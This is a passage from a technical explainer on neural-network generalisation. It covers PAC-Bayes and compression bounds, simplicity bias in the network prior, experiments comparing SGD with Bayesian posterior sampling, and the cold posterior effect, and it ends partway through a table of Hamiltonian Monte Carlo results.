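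Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation on ten handwritten digits from MNIST. They drew ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons, and the frequencies of the labellings agreed closely with those from the Gaussian process. For thousands of images they needed a second approximation, because no simple formula gives the probability of so many signs at once. On 1,000 images, two standard methods gave values of ln P(S) within about 10% of each other. The method they chose appeared to overestimate probabilities, and overestimating P(S) makes the bound too low, so the resulting figures are better read as estimates than as strict guarantees.

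### How closely the bound follows the measured error

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for 10,000 training images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They merged each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five.

| Data | Convolutional network: test error | Bound | Fully connected network: test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
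| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the three datasets correctly, but they are loose. For MNIST they are more than five times the measured error, and for CIFAR-10 they are about as high as the error from guessing.

A more demanding test is to corrupt the labels, as in the random-label experiment. As the share of corrupted labels grew, the test error and the bound rose together, and P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. A bound based on the network's capacity could not reflect this change, because the network stays the same. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that Zhang and colleagues proposed this comparison as a test for any measure of generalisation, and that PAC-Bayes bounds pass it. No prior can be chosen to rig the test, because for completely random labels ln(1/P(S)) averages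 at least m ln 2 under any prior, and at that value the bound equals the error rate of random guessing.

The bound also depends on the variances chosen for the Gaussian process. With a different choice for the fully connected network, the bound wrongly ranked MNIST as harder than Fashion-MNIST. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after SGD training and found it was about ten times smaller than the values behind their main results. With this variance, every bound rose above 50%. They suggest that SGD may have a further bias towards good solutions that random sampling lacks. If so, the architecture explanation would be incomplete. However, the measured variance is not necessarily the right one to use, because it also depends on the shape of the region that fits the data.

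### Varying the strength of the bias

Some other property of the networks could explain a correlation between simplicity and generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by changing the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the architecture fixed. They used tanh networks, whose prior becomes less skewed as larger initial weights move them from the ordered into the chaotic regime.

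Their networks had seven input bits, ten layers and 40 neurons per layer. They compared networks with an initial weight scale σ_w of 1, where the prior resembles that of a ReLU network, to networks with a σ_w of 8, which is deep in the chaotic regime. They chose target functions with a wide range of LZ complexity, trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for every target, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong.

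On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 had a much lower test error than those with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. As expected, the most common learned function was usually simpler than the target for σ_w = 1 and more complex for σ_w = 8. A learner that picked at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

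Mingard and colleagues estimate that the σ_w = 8 prior makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias is still too weak, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with probability proportional to 2^−0.9K, complex functions dominate the prior. Functions of 120 bits are then, as a group, 2^10 or about a thousand times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

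In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a maximum complexity. The random learner generalised best when this limit equalled the complexity of the target, and its error rose steadily as they raised the limit. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, since they rarely found the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed. So a strong prior can replace a capacity limit without making complex functions impossible to learn.

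Changing σ_w also changes where SGD starts, so the training path could still explain the difference in test error. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without simulating training. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the error of the most accurate functions at that level. The result reproduced the main features of what SGD found for both values of σ_w and several training set sizes. This is stronger evidence for the prior than the difference in test error alone, but it doesn't predict which individual function SGD finds, only how complex that function is likely to be.

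They also trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger initial weights and more layers, both of which push the network further into chaos, again raised the test error. On MNIST, corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels reduced the advantage of networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity. For images of this size they could measure the complexity of random functions but could not calculate the predicted posterior, so the evidence is less direct than for seven-bit inputs.

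### Soft inductive biases and compressed size

Wilson uses the term soft inductive bias for a preference among functions that rules none of them out. His example is a high-order polynomial, the textbook case of overfitting, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

loss = error on the data + Σ_j γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty uses only the constant and linear terms. If the data are noise, the polynomial uses as many terms as it needs. Wilson shows that a 150th-order polynomial of this kind can fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data sensibly. In his comparison on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with the penalty did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size. He concludes that neural networks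 are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise on real data, and that theories older than deep learning can explain this.

One of these theories gives a bound for a single trained network h rather than for an average over a posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2m) )

where Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 for classification error. The prior P can again be any distribution fixed before training. If it gives more probability to networks with shorter descriptions, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the size in bits of the file that stores the compressed network. To calculate the bound, one trains the network in any way, compresses it and reads off the file size.

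For example, with 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a network that has zero training error and compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, has a test error of at most about 24%. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights. Stored uncompressed at 32 bits per weight, it would give a meaningless bound of about 1,900%. Useful bounds therefore require drastic compression. The best bound Wilson cites for CIFAR-10 limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

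Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, explain that such image bounds depend on heavily altered training procedures. Earlier bounds for language models were similarly limited because they only worked for compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. Those bounds counted each document as one example. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted each token, which gave them far more examples, and used a theorem that does not require the tokens to be independent. They could then apply their bounds to publicly available Llama 2 models, with each weight rounded to two bits after training, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

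| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These bounds cover new next tokens after contexts from the dataset, but not new contexts. They also get worse as the models get larger, because the file grows while the dataset stays the same. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models whose training data grow along with them. The number of weights per token then stays roughly constant, while the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights reduces performance less, so the bound improves with size. Wilson points out that many language models are not overparameterised, so their success is less puzzling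 than that of the image networks.

A compression bound can show that a trained network is simple enough to generalise, but not what made it simple. It applies both to networks found by SGD and to those found by guess and check. Wilson's case for the architecture therefore relies on other evidence, including the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues. He argues that adding weights expands the regions where the loss stays low under small changes to the weights, and that the solutions there are easier to compress. He thinks the bias of SGD can improve generalisation but is not necessary for it.

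### The no-free-lunch objection

By the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally well on average across all possible targets. With seven-bit inputs and 64 training examples, if all targets are equally likely, each of the 64 remaining labels is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every learner then gets half of them wrong on average, however simple its prior. A simplicity bias can help on some targets only by hurting on others, so researchers would seem to need a different bias for each kind of problem.

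Wilson's answer draws on work by Micah Goldblum and co-authors, who argue that real data are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible datasets. Of all 128-bit strings, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The theorems therefore average almost entirely over patternless targets, on which nobody expects to do well. If real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks are biased towards it, one architecture can work on many kinds of problem. Wilson sees evidence for this in the spread of transformers from language to most other fields. Goldblum and co-authors also derived guarantees for networks designed for images but applied to tabular data.

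This is a good reply to the claim that no general-purpose bias could work, but it does not fully establish the first assumption. A target can have a short program and still have a tiny prior probability, as parity does. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks trained by gradient methods on a subset of the inputs essentially failed to learn parity in experiments with 16 to 128 input bits. Real data must therefore be simple in the particular sense that a network's prior favours, which low Kolmogorov complexity alone does not ensure. The success of networks on photographs and text suggests that much real data meets this condition, but using that success as evidence is partly circular unless someone also measures P(S) or a similar quantity independently, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did.

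### When a simplicity bias hurts

A simplicity bias can also be too strong. If the prior probability of each function were proportional to 2^−1.1K, functions of 120 bits would be about a thousand times less likely as a group than functions of 20 bits, and the network would need more data to find a complex target. Mingard and colleagues could not make their networks' bias much stronger, but they warn that complex functions could become hard to find, citing a 2020 paper by Harshay Shah and co-authors on the pitfalls of simplicity bias. The failure of ReLU networks on arithmetic tasks in Teney and colleagues' experiments is a practical example.

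A simple function can also be the wrong one when the test data come from a different source. Suppose that in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A function that only checks the colour of the ground fits these photographs perfectly and may be far simpler than one that recognises the animals. It will do well on test photographs from the same collection, which is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, but it will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

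Whether a bias helps with such shifts depends on what it favours. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained networks to distinguish two types of jet, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Half the networks were penalised for changing their answer when the jet was viewed from a different moving frame, a change that in theory should make little difference. Accuracy on the original task was about 94% with or without the penalty. When Glowacki replaced one of the two types with a similar one that the networks had not seen, average accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without it. However, there were only three networks of each kind, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

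## Whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their Bayesian probability

The architecture explanation assumes that SGD finds each function that fits the data with roughly its Bayesian posterior probability. For linear regression, gradient descent from random starting weights provably matches the posterior exactly. No such theorem covers ordinary neural networks, so the evidence for them comes mainly from an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who trained the same network up to a million times and counted how often it reached each function.

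### Linear regression, where the match is exact

In a simple case, a model with two weights predicts w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 and has a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. Every pair of weights on the line w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 fits this example perfectly, so the data do not determine the position along the line. Gradient descent on the loss ½(w·x − 5)² starts from weights each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

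The gradient is (w·x − 5)x, a multiple of (1, 2). Each step therefore moves the weights parallel to (1, 2) and leaves their position along the perpendicular direction, (2, −1), unchanged. A run that starts at (2, 0), for example, ends at (2.6, 1.2). In general, we can write the starting point as

w_start = a (1, 2)/√5 + b (2, −1)/√5

where a and b are independent and also have mean 0 and variance 1. Descent changes a until the model fits the example, which happens at a = √5, and never touches b. It ends at

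w_end = (1, 2) + b (2, −1)/√5

Guess and check instead draws weights from the same bell curves and keeps only those that fit the example (strictly, to within a tiny tolerance). That also fixes a at √5. Since a and b are independent, fixing a leaves the distribution of b unchanged. The surviving draws therefore have the same distribution as the end points of gradient descent, so each run of gradient descent gives one exact sample from the posterior.

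Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron, Richard Turner and Zoubin Ghahramani called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a paper for the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020), they proved that it works for general overparameterised linear regression with noiseless targets, and Osband and co-authors extended it to noisy targets. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the idea to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille.

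### Why the proof does not carry over to networks

The proof needs a model that is linear in its weights, but the inputs can be any fixed features. It therefore covers a network whose earlier layers keep their random starting weights while the last layer is trained. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that as such a network becomes infinitely wide, each trained copy becomes an exact sample from the posterior of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

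Normal training changes every layer. In the infinite-width limit, the weights move so little that the network still behaves like a linear model:

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ_t − θ_0)

Here f_0 is the random function at the start and ∇f_0(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output on x. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ(x, x′) = ∇f_0(x) · ∇f_0(x′), compares these lists for two inputs and determines how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Although the model is linear, the proof does not apply here, because the starting function varies according to the NNGP kernel K, whereas training moves it according to Θ, which also includes the contribution of the earlier layers. Lee and colleagues found that the trained networks still follow a Gaussian process, but one that is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They mention one possible exception, when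 K and Θ are proportional, as in a network without threshold terms whose activation function leaves its input unchanged.

The model with two weights shows what goes wrong. Let w_1 play the part of the last layer and w_2 that of the earlier layers. Draw w_1 at random as before, but start w_2 at 0, so that it adds nothing to the randomness of the initial function, and then train both. Descent ends at

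(1, 2) + 0.4 w_1,start (2, −1)

If the prior fixes w_2 at 0, the only weights that fit the example are (5, 0), and descent almost never ends there. If the prior gives both weights a variance of 1, the average end point of descent matches the posterior mean, but its variance along (2, −1) is 0.8, while the posterior variance is 1. Neither prior gives the distribution that descent produces.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch in wide networks to this missing variance. To correct it, they add a random function to each network's output and keep it fixed during training. In the toy model, this means giving w_2 a random starting value. In the infinite-width limit, the trained networks are then exact posterior samples, but for a prior with kernel Θ rather than the NNGP prior.

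In a network of ordinary width, the features also change during training. Even in the model f(x) = uvx, the gradient for u is proportional to v, so the gradient's direction changes as v changes, and no perpendicular component of the starting weights stays fixed. Mingard and colleagues write that the NTK can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the posterior. That claim is too strong for a network that trains all its layers, given the result of Lee and colleagues. Experiments are needed to determine how closely SGD follows the posterior in practice.

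### A million training runs on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues measured both probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (journal version 2021). Their main network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and about 1.85 million weights. The task was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images.

For each run, they drew new starting weights and trained with SGD on the squared error, using batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. They stopped when the training error reached zero and identified the function by the labels the network gave the 100 test images. They used the true test labels only to calculate the test error. They estimated P_SGD(f|S) as the share of a million runs that ended at f.

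Guess and check would never finish with 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B(f|S) with the NNGP, a calculation that involves no training path or learning rate. They treated the two classes as targets of −1 and 1 and conditioned the Gaussian process on the training targets, with a noise variance of 0.002. They then drew a million sets of outputs for the test images and used the sign of each output as the image's label.

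The Gaussian process misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and SGD 1.88%. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws and 97.70% of the SGD runs. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. For functions like these, the probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average probability of all 2^100 possible functions is about 10^−30.

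The Gaussian process did slightly better than SGD, though it should have done far worse if most of the bias towards good functions came from SGD. The other 2.30% of SGD runs, about 23,000, ended at functions that the Gaussian process never produced in a million draws, so the methods do differ, but here the difference didn't help SGD.

The comparison covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample. For rarer ones, Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with expectation propagation (EP), which approximates a complicated distribution with a Gaussian. On average, the estimated probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of test errors. The estimates are only a rough guide, because they added up to about 0.1 over all functions instead of 1. Nobody can measure P_SGD for functions this rare, but Mingard and colleagues conjecture that it falls in the same way.

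### Other networks, data and optimisers

They repeated the comparison with several variants of SGD, including Adam and Adadelta, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. The table lists the cases where they sampled from both distributions and reported the overlap. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a type of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Network and data | Optimiser | Test error, optimiser | Test error, Gaussian process | Share of optimiser runs at shared functions | Share of Gaussian process draws at shared functions |
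|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere measurements | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The shares depend partly on the number of samples, because a rare function can be missing from a small sample by chance. The LSTM row uses only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 draws, which could explain some of its lower overlap. On the ionosphere data, with just 301 training examples, Adam almost always ended at functions that the Gaussian process also found, but more than half of the Gaussian process's draws were functions that Adam never reached.

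Convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST gave a closer match. With squared error, SGD and the Gaussian process both produced the same function more than 99% of the time, and their average errors were 2.01% and 2.00%. Because one function dominates, this result reveals little about whether the probabilities of the others are in proportion. Changing the architecture gives a better test. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch of the image, and trained with Adam. The probability of the most common function with one error rose under both Adam and the posterior, and Adam's average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

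This last comparison used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for which the posterior has no exact formula. Mingard and colleagues therefore relied on EP, which tends to underestimate probabilities, and rescaled its estimates to add up to 1. The scaling factor was 3.59 for the main MNIST network and 115,000 for the LSTM trained with cross-entropy. The LSTM plot can still show that functions rank in a similar order under Adam and the posterior, but it is poor evidence that their probabilities agree.

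Mingard and colleagues also drew ten million samples from the NTK's prediction for the MNIST network. The average error of these samples was 1.69%, close to that of SGD and the NNGP. But the sampled functions accounted for only 65.8% of SGD runs, compared with 97.70% for the NNGP, even though the NTK describes gradient descent and the NNGP does not. The share was lower because the NTK samples were heavily concentrated on one function with two errors. The researchers suspected that the NTK's assumption of infinitely small steps was responsible, but they had not established the cause.

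### Where the match weakens

SGD and the Gaussian process disagree most clearly in the last row of the table. Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, trained the network until it fitted every label, and used a test set of 50 images. SGD's error was more than twice that of the Gaussian process. SGD still found nearly every function with a high posterior probability, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process samples.

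With clean labels and the same number of test images, SGD had an error of 2.64% and the Gaussian process 3.22%, so the smaller test set does not explain the result with noisy labels. When labels are noisy, as they are in many real datasets, the optimiser has a large effect of its own and makes the predictions worse.

The match was also looser with less data. When the networks were trained with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, on 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the functions that the Gaussian process found covered only about 40% of the probability in Adagrad's distribution over functions. Adding data made both distributions more concentrated and brought them closer together.

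The optimiser's settings affect test error even with clean labels and 10,000 images. The next table gives the average test error of the main MNIST network trained with cross-entropy. Every row has the same architecture and training set, and therefore the same P_B, so all the variation comes from training.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
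| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Raising the learning rate for batches of 512 gave the same error as batches of 128 and nearly the same probabilities for the most common functions. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead gave lower error. These results make it hard to attribute a preference for good functions to small batch size itself.

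The error rises from 1% in the best row to 2.7% in the worst, which matters when choosing an optimiser. But that difference is small compared with the 50% error of a random choice among the functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues therefore describe the posterior as a "first order" influence and the optimiser settings as a "second order" one.

### The basin-size argument

SGD follows the slope of a loss surface, so it is not obvious why it should find functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling. Mingard and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic explanation. They treat P_B(f|S) as the volume of f in weight space and P_SGD(f|S) as the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which SGD ends at f. If the volumes of different functions vary over many orders of magnitude, a function with a huge volume will probably also have a huge basin.

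Suppose one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, and the slope of the loss favours the smaller one by a factor of 1,000. SGD will still find the larger one 10^17 times as often. But if the larger function has only ten times the volume, the same factor of 1,000 means SGD will find the smaller one 100 times as often.

The argument therefore implies that the match should weaken when the posterior is less skewed. The experiment with random labels agrees with this. As more labels were corrupted, the posterior probability fell less steeply with the number of errors, and the combined probability of a vast number of functions with moderate error began to rival that of the few good ones. Mingard and colleagues also say they would not expect the match for an arbitrary learner.

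They compare training to the evolution of RNA molecules, which fold into particular shapes. Far more sequences fold into some shapes than into others, and the shapes found in nature occur roughly as often as they would among random sequences. This is because evolution comes across common shapes first and may never reach the rare ones, even if they would work better. Training that stops at the first set of weights with no errors could work in a similar way.

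An alternative explanation from statistical physics is that gradient descent with a small amount of uniform noise eventually visits regions of weight space with probabilities that have the form of a Bayesian posterior. But SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and reaching that distribution could take far longer than anyone trains a network. Mingard and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with evolution.

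This argument is not a proof, because few training paths may reach a large region, and many small basins can together occupy more volume than a large one. The argument makes the measured match less surprising, but untested networks and data still need to be measured.

### Objections to the experiment

The posterior describes an infinitely wide network, whereas the trained networks have finite width. It also requires outputs close to −1 or 1, although the definition of P_B only requires the right labels. To test whether these differences matter, Mingard and colleagues returned to the small network with seven input bits, where they could use guess and check. They drew 10^10 sets of weights, kept those that gave the right output on 32 of the 128 inputs, and compared the resulting functions with those that SGD found. The two sets of probabilities were correlated and similar in size for every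 target function they tried. SGD with cross-entropy roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. This is a small difference on a logarithmic scale, but it can noticeably change the average error when one function dominates. The Gaussian process with squared error also agreed reasonably well with direct sampling, while EP gave values much too low for the more complex targets.

This is a good answer for small networks with simple targets. The targets had to be simple because otherwise too few random networks would have fitted the training inputs. The answer does not settle what happens on harder tasks where networks improve by learning new features. The NNGP's features are fixed, so on such tasks it could be a poor substitute for both the finite network's posterior and SGD.

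A test set of 100 images is also very small. Mingard and colleagues could not enlarge it much, because doubling it roughly squares the number of training runs needed. A second set of 100 images gave a similar match. They found that, for the functions they could sample, errors on different images were nearly independent, which would let them estimate the probabilities for a larger test set by multiplying those for smaller ones.

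This independence also makes the main result less impressive than it looks in a plot of 913 matching functions. Suppose that only three test images are hard, and that a learner misclassifies them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. These three numbers determine the probabilities of all eight possible functions: 0.36 for no errors, 0.36 for an error on the first image only, 0.09 for an error on the second only, and so on. Two learners that agree on the three numbers must agree on all eight functions, so the 913 matches are not 913 separate confirmations. Much of the agreement arises because SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same few digits, which Mingard and colleagues give as part of the explanation.

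All the tasks had two classes and low error rates. This is also because of the method, which only works if the same function turns up repeatedly. If a learner gets each of 100 images wrong with a probability of 2%, independently, it produces the function with no errors in 13% of runs. At 10%, that falls to about 3 in 100,000 runs. At 32%, the error rate that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured for a convolutional network on two-class CIFAR-10, the fraction is about 2 × 10^−17. For the film reviews, Mingard and colleagues removed the most common words so that some functions would be frequent enough to count.

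Mingard and colleagues therefore tested only tasks on which the posterior is highly concentrated. According to the basin-size argument, SGD should match the posterior best on these tasks. They acknowledge that the optimiser could have a larger effect where errors are more common. Their results support the architecture explanation for easy image tasks, but applying them to ImageNet or language models would be an extrapolation.

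Mingard and colleagues stopped SGD as soon as it made no training errors, which could affect the comparison because it leaves the network at the edge of the region that fits the data, while the posterior covers the whole region. This matters less in a space with very many dimensions, where nearly all the volume lies close to the edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume. SGD may still cover the edge unevenly, however. Mingard and colleagues also continued training for 64 further passes through the data, which lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and generally brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior. Stopping early therefore does not seem to have created the match, though much longer training might move the network away from the posterior again.

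Finally, the two methods may match only because both are accurate. If two learners each get 98% of the images right and the same images are hard for both, many of the functions they produce will coincide. The NTK result is the best evidence against this explanation. The NTK's error was within 0.2 percentage points of SGD's, yet it missed functions that account for about a third of SGD's probability, so similar accuracy does not ensure a match as close as the Gaussian process achieved.

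The objection also assumes that the Gaussian process is accurate without explaining why. Its error of 1.61% is arguably stronger evidence for the architecture explanation than the correlation between the two sets of probabilities, because it means that, on this task, the prior and the training data are enough for good generalisation without any bias from SGD. It does not rule out a bias in SGD that would also be enough on its own.

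## Bayesian sampling and volume estimates in finite networks

Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network in place of the posterior of the network they trained. Sampling a finite network's posterior directly takes an enormous amount of computation. An alternative that needs less computation is to estimate how much of the weight space around one trained network gives nearly the same behaviour.

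### The gap between infinite-width predictors and trained networks

In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors used the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10. The kernel classified about 77% of the test images correctly, roughly six percentage points fewer than a trained finite network of the same design. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), by Jaehoon Lee and co-authors, made a much broader comparison. The infinite-width predictors did better than trained fully connected networks but worse than trained convolutional ones, and the NNGP often did better than the NTK.

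The shortfall on convolutional networks could mean that SGD has a helpful bias which the posterior lacks. But infinite width also prevents a network from learning features, and a Bayesian posterior can learn features too. A network with no activation function, n hidden neurons and a single input fixed at 1 is enough to show this:

f = (u_1v_1 + … + u_nv_n) / √n

Every weight has mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior, so the average of v_1² is 1. The only training example has the target 5. Among the weights that fit this example, the average of v_1² is about 5.5 with one hidden neuron, about 1.02 with 1,000, and 1 in the infinite-width limit. So the hidden weights adapt to the data without any training algorithm, but only at finite width.

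Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky worked out this effect in 2021 for deep linear networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. In these networks, the posterior's kernel depends on the training targets, unlike the NNGP kernel. In 2023, Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa derived exact formulas for deep linear networks of any size with one output. With large datasets, the departure from the infinite-width result depends on the number of layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. This quantity is 100 for a network with ten layers, 10,000 examples and a width of 1,000, so the infinite-width limit can be misleading even for a fairly wide network.

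The gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for a bias of SGD. But researchers can't use linear networks to measure how much of the gap comes from feature learning. They have to sample the posterior of a nonlinear network.

### How samplers work

Samplers usually define the posterior through an energy:

U(θ) = −Σ ln p(y_i|x_i, θ) − ln P_par(θ)

The sum runs over the training examples, and p(y_i|x_i, θ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The sampler draws weights with a density proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), where the temperature T is 1 for the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The P_B(f|S) of guess and check rules out any network that makes a training error, whereas this posterior only makes a network less likely if it fits badly. If two networks differ only in that one gives a correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the posterior density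 of the first is 99 times that of the second.

Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient descent:

θ_new = θ − η ∇U(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ

where ξ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient pulls the weights towards low energy and the noise pushes them around. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the time spent in each region becomes proportional to its posterior probability. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the gradient from small batches. With T = 0 the added noise disappears, leaving ordinary SGD.

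Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface of height U(θ). It gives the particle a random momentum m, follows its path for many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. The total energy H = U(θ) + |m|²/2 would stay constant along an exact path. Because the computed path is approximate, HMC accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)) and otherwise repeats the previous sample. With this correction, the samples converge to the target distribution, but every step needs the gradient over the whole training set.

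### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum to sample weights for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At temperature T = 1, this average was less accurate than a single network trained with SGD, which scored 92.22%. At temperatures below 0.1, it was more accurate than the SGD network. On film reviews, temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best. They called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

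A temperature of 1/k is equivalent to counting every training example k times and narrowing the prior to match, which has no justification in Bayesian theory. The effect was also a problem for the architecture explanation, because if a real network's posterior predicts worse than SGD, part of SGD's success must come from something other than architecture and initialisation.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in the sampler and found none. On small networks, with data generated from the prior itself, their method agreed with HMC and T = 1 was best. On CIFAR-10, low temperatures worked best at every batch size and prior variance they tried. They suspected the prior, because a ResNet-20 drawn from it tended to put nearly all the training images in the same few classes. They also trained a network with SGD, switched to sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back. The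 network returned to its earlier accuracy under SGD, so sampling had not destroyed any advantage from the original starting point.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found a simpler cause in data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, so Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code with and without this augmentation. They also tried both batch normalisation and filter response normalisation, because only the first makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

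| Normalisation | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Lowering the temperature helped only with data augmentation. This makes sense because training on many versions of each image provides more evidence than U(θ) includes, and a lower temperature compensates for this.

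The cold posterior effect may also have causes other than augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of these three factors alone. Curation matters because dataset builders often discard images on which the human labellers disagree, so each remaining label is more reliable than the model assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies that the posterior at T = 1 underfits the data. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and to the way the model treats class labels, rather than to a defect in the posterior. The original result is therefore no longer good evidence that SGD has a bias the posterior lacks.

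### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found

Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation, using 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and no augmentation. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using all the images. They ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and collected 720 samples. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of SGD through the data, whereas they trained each SGD network for 500 passes.

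The table shows results on the ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to the same images. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method's top prediction matches that of HMC. The agreement figure for HMC is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
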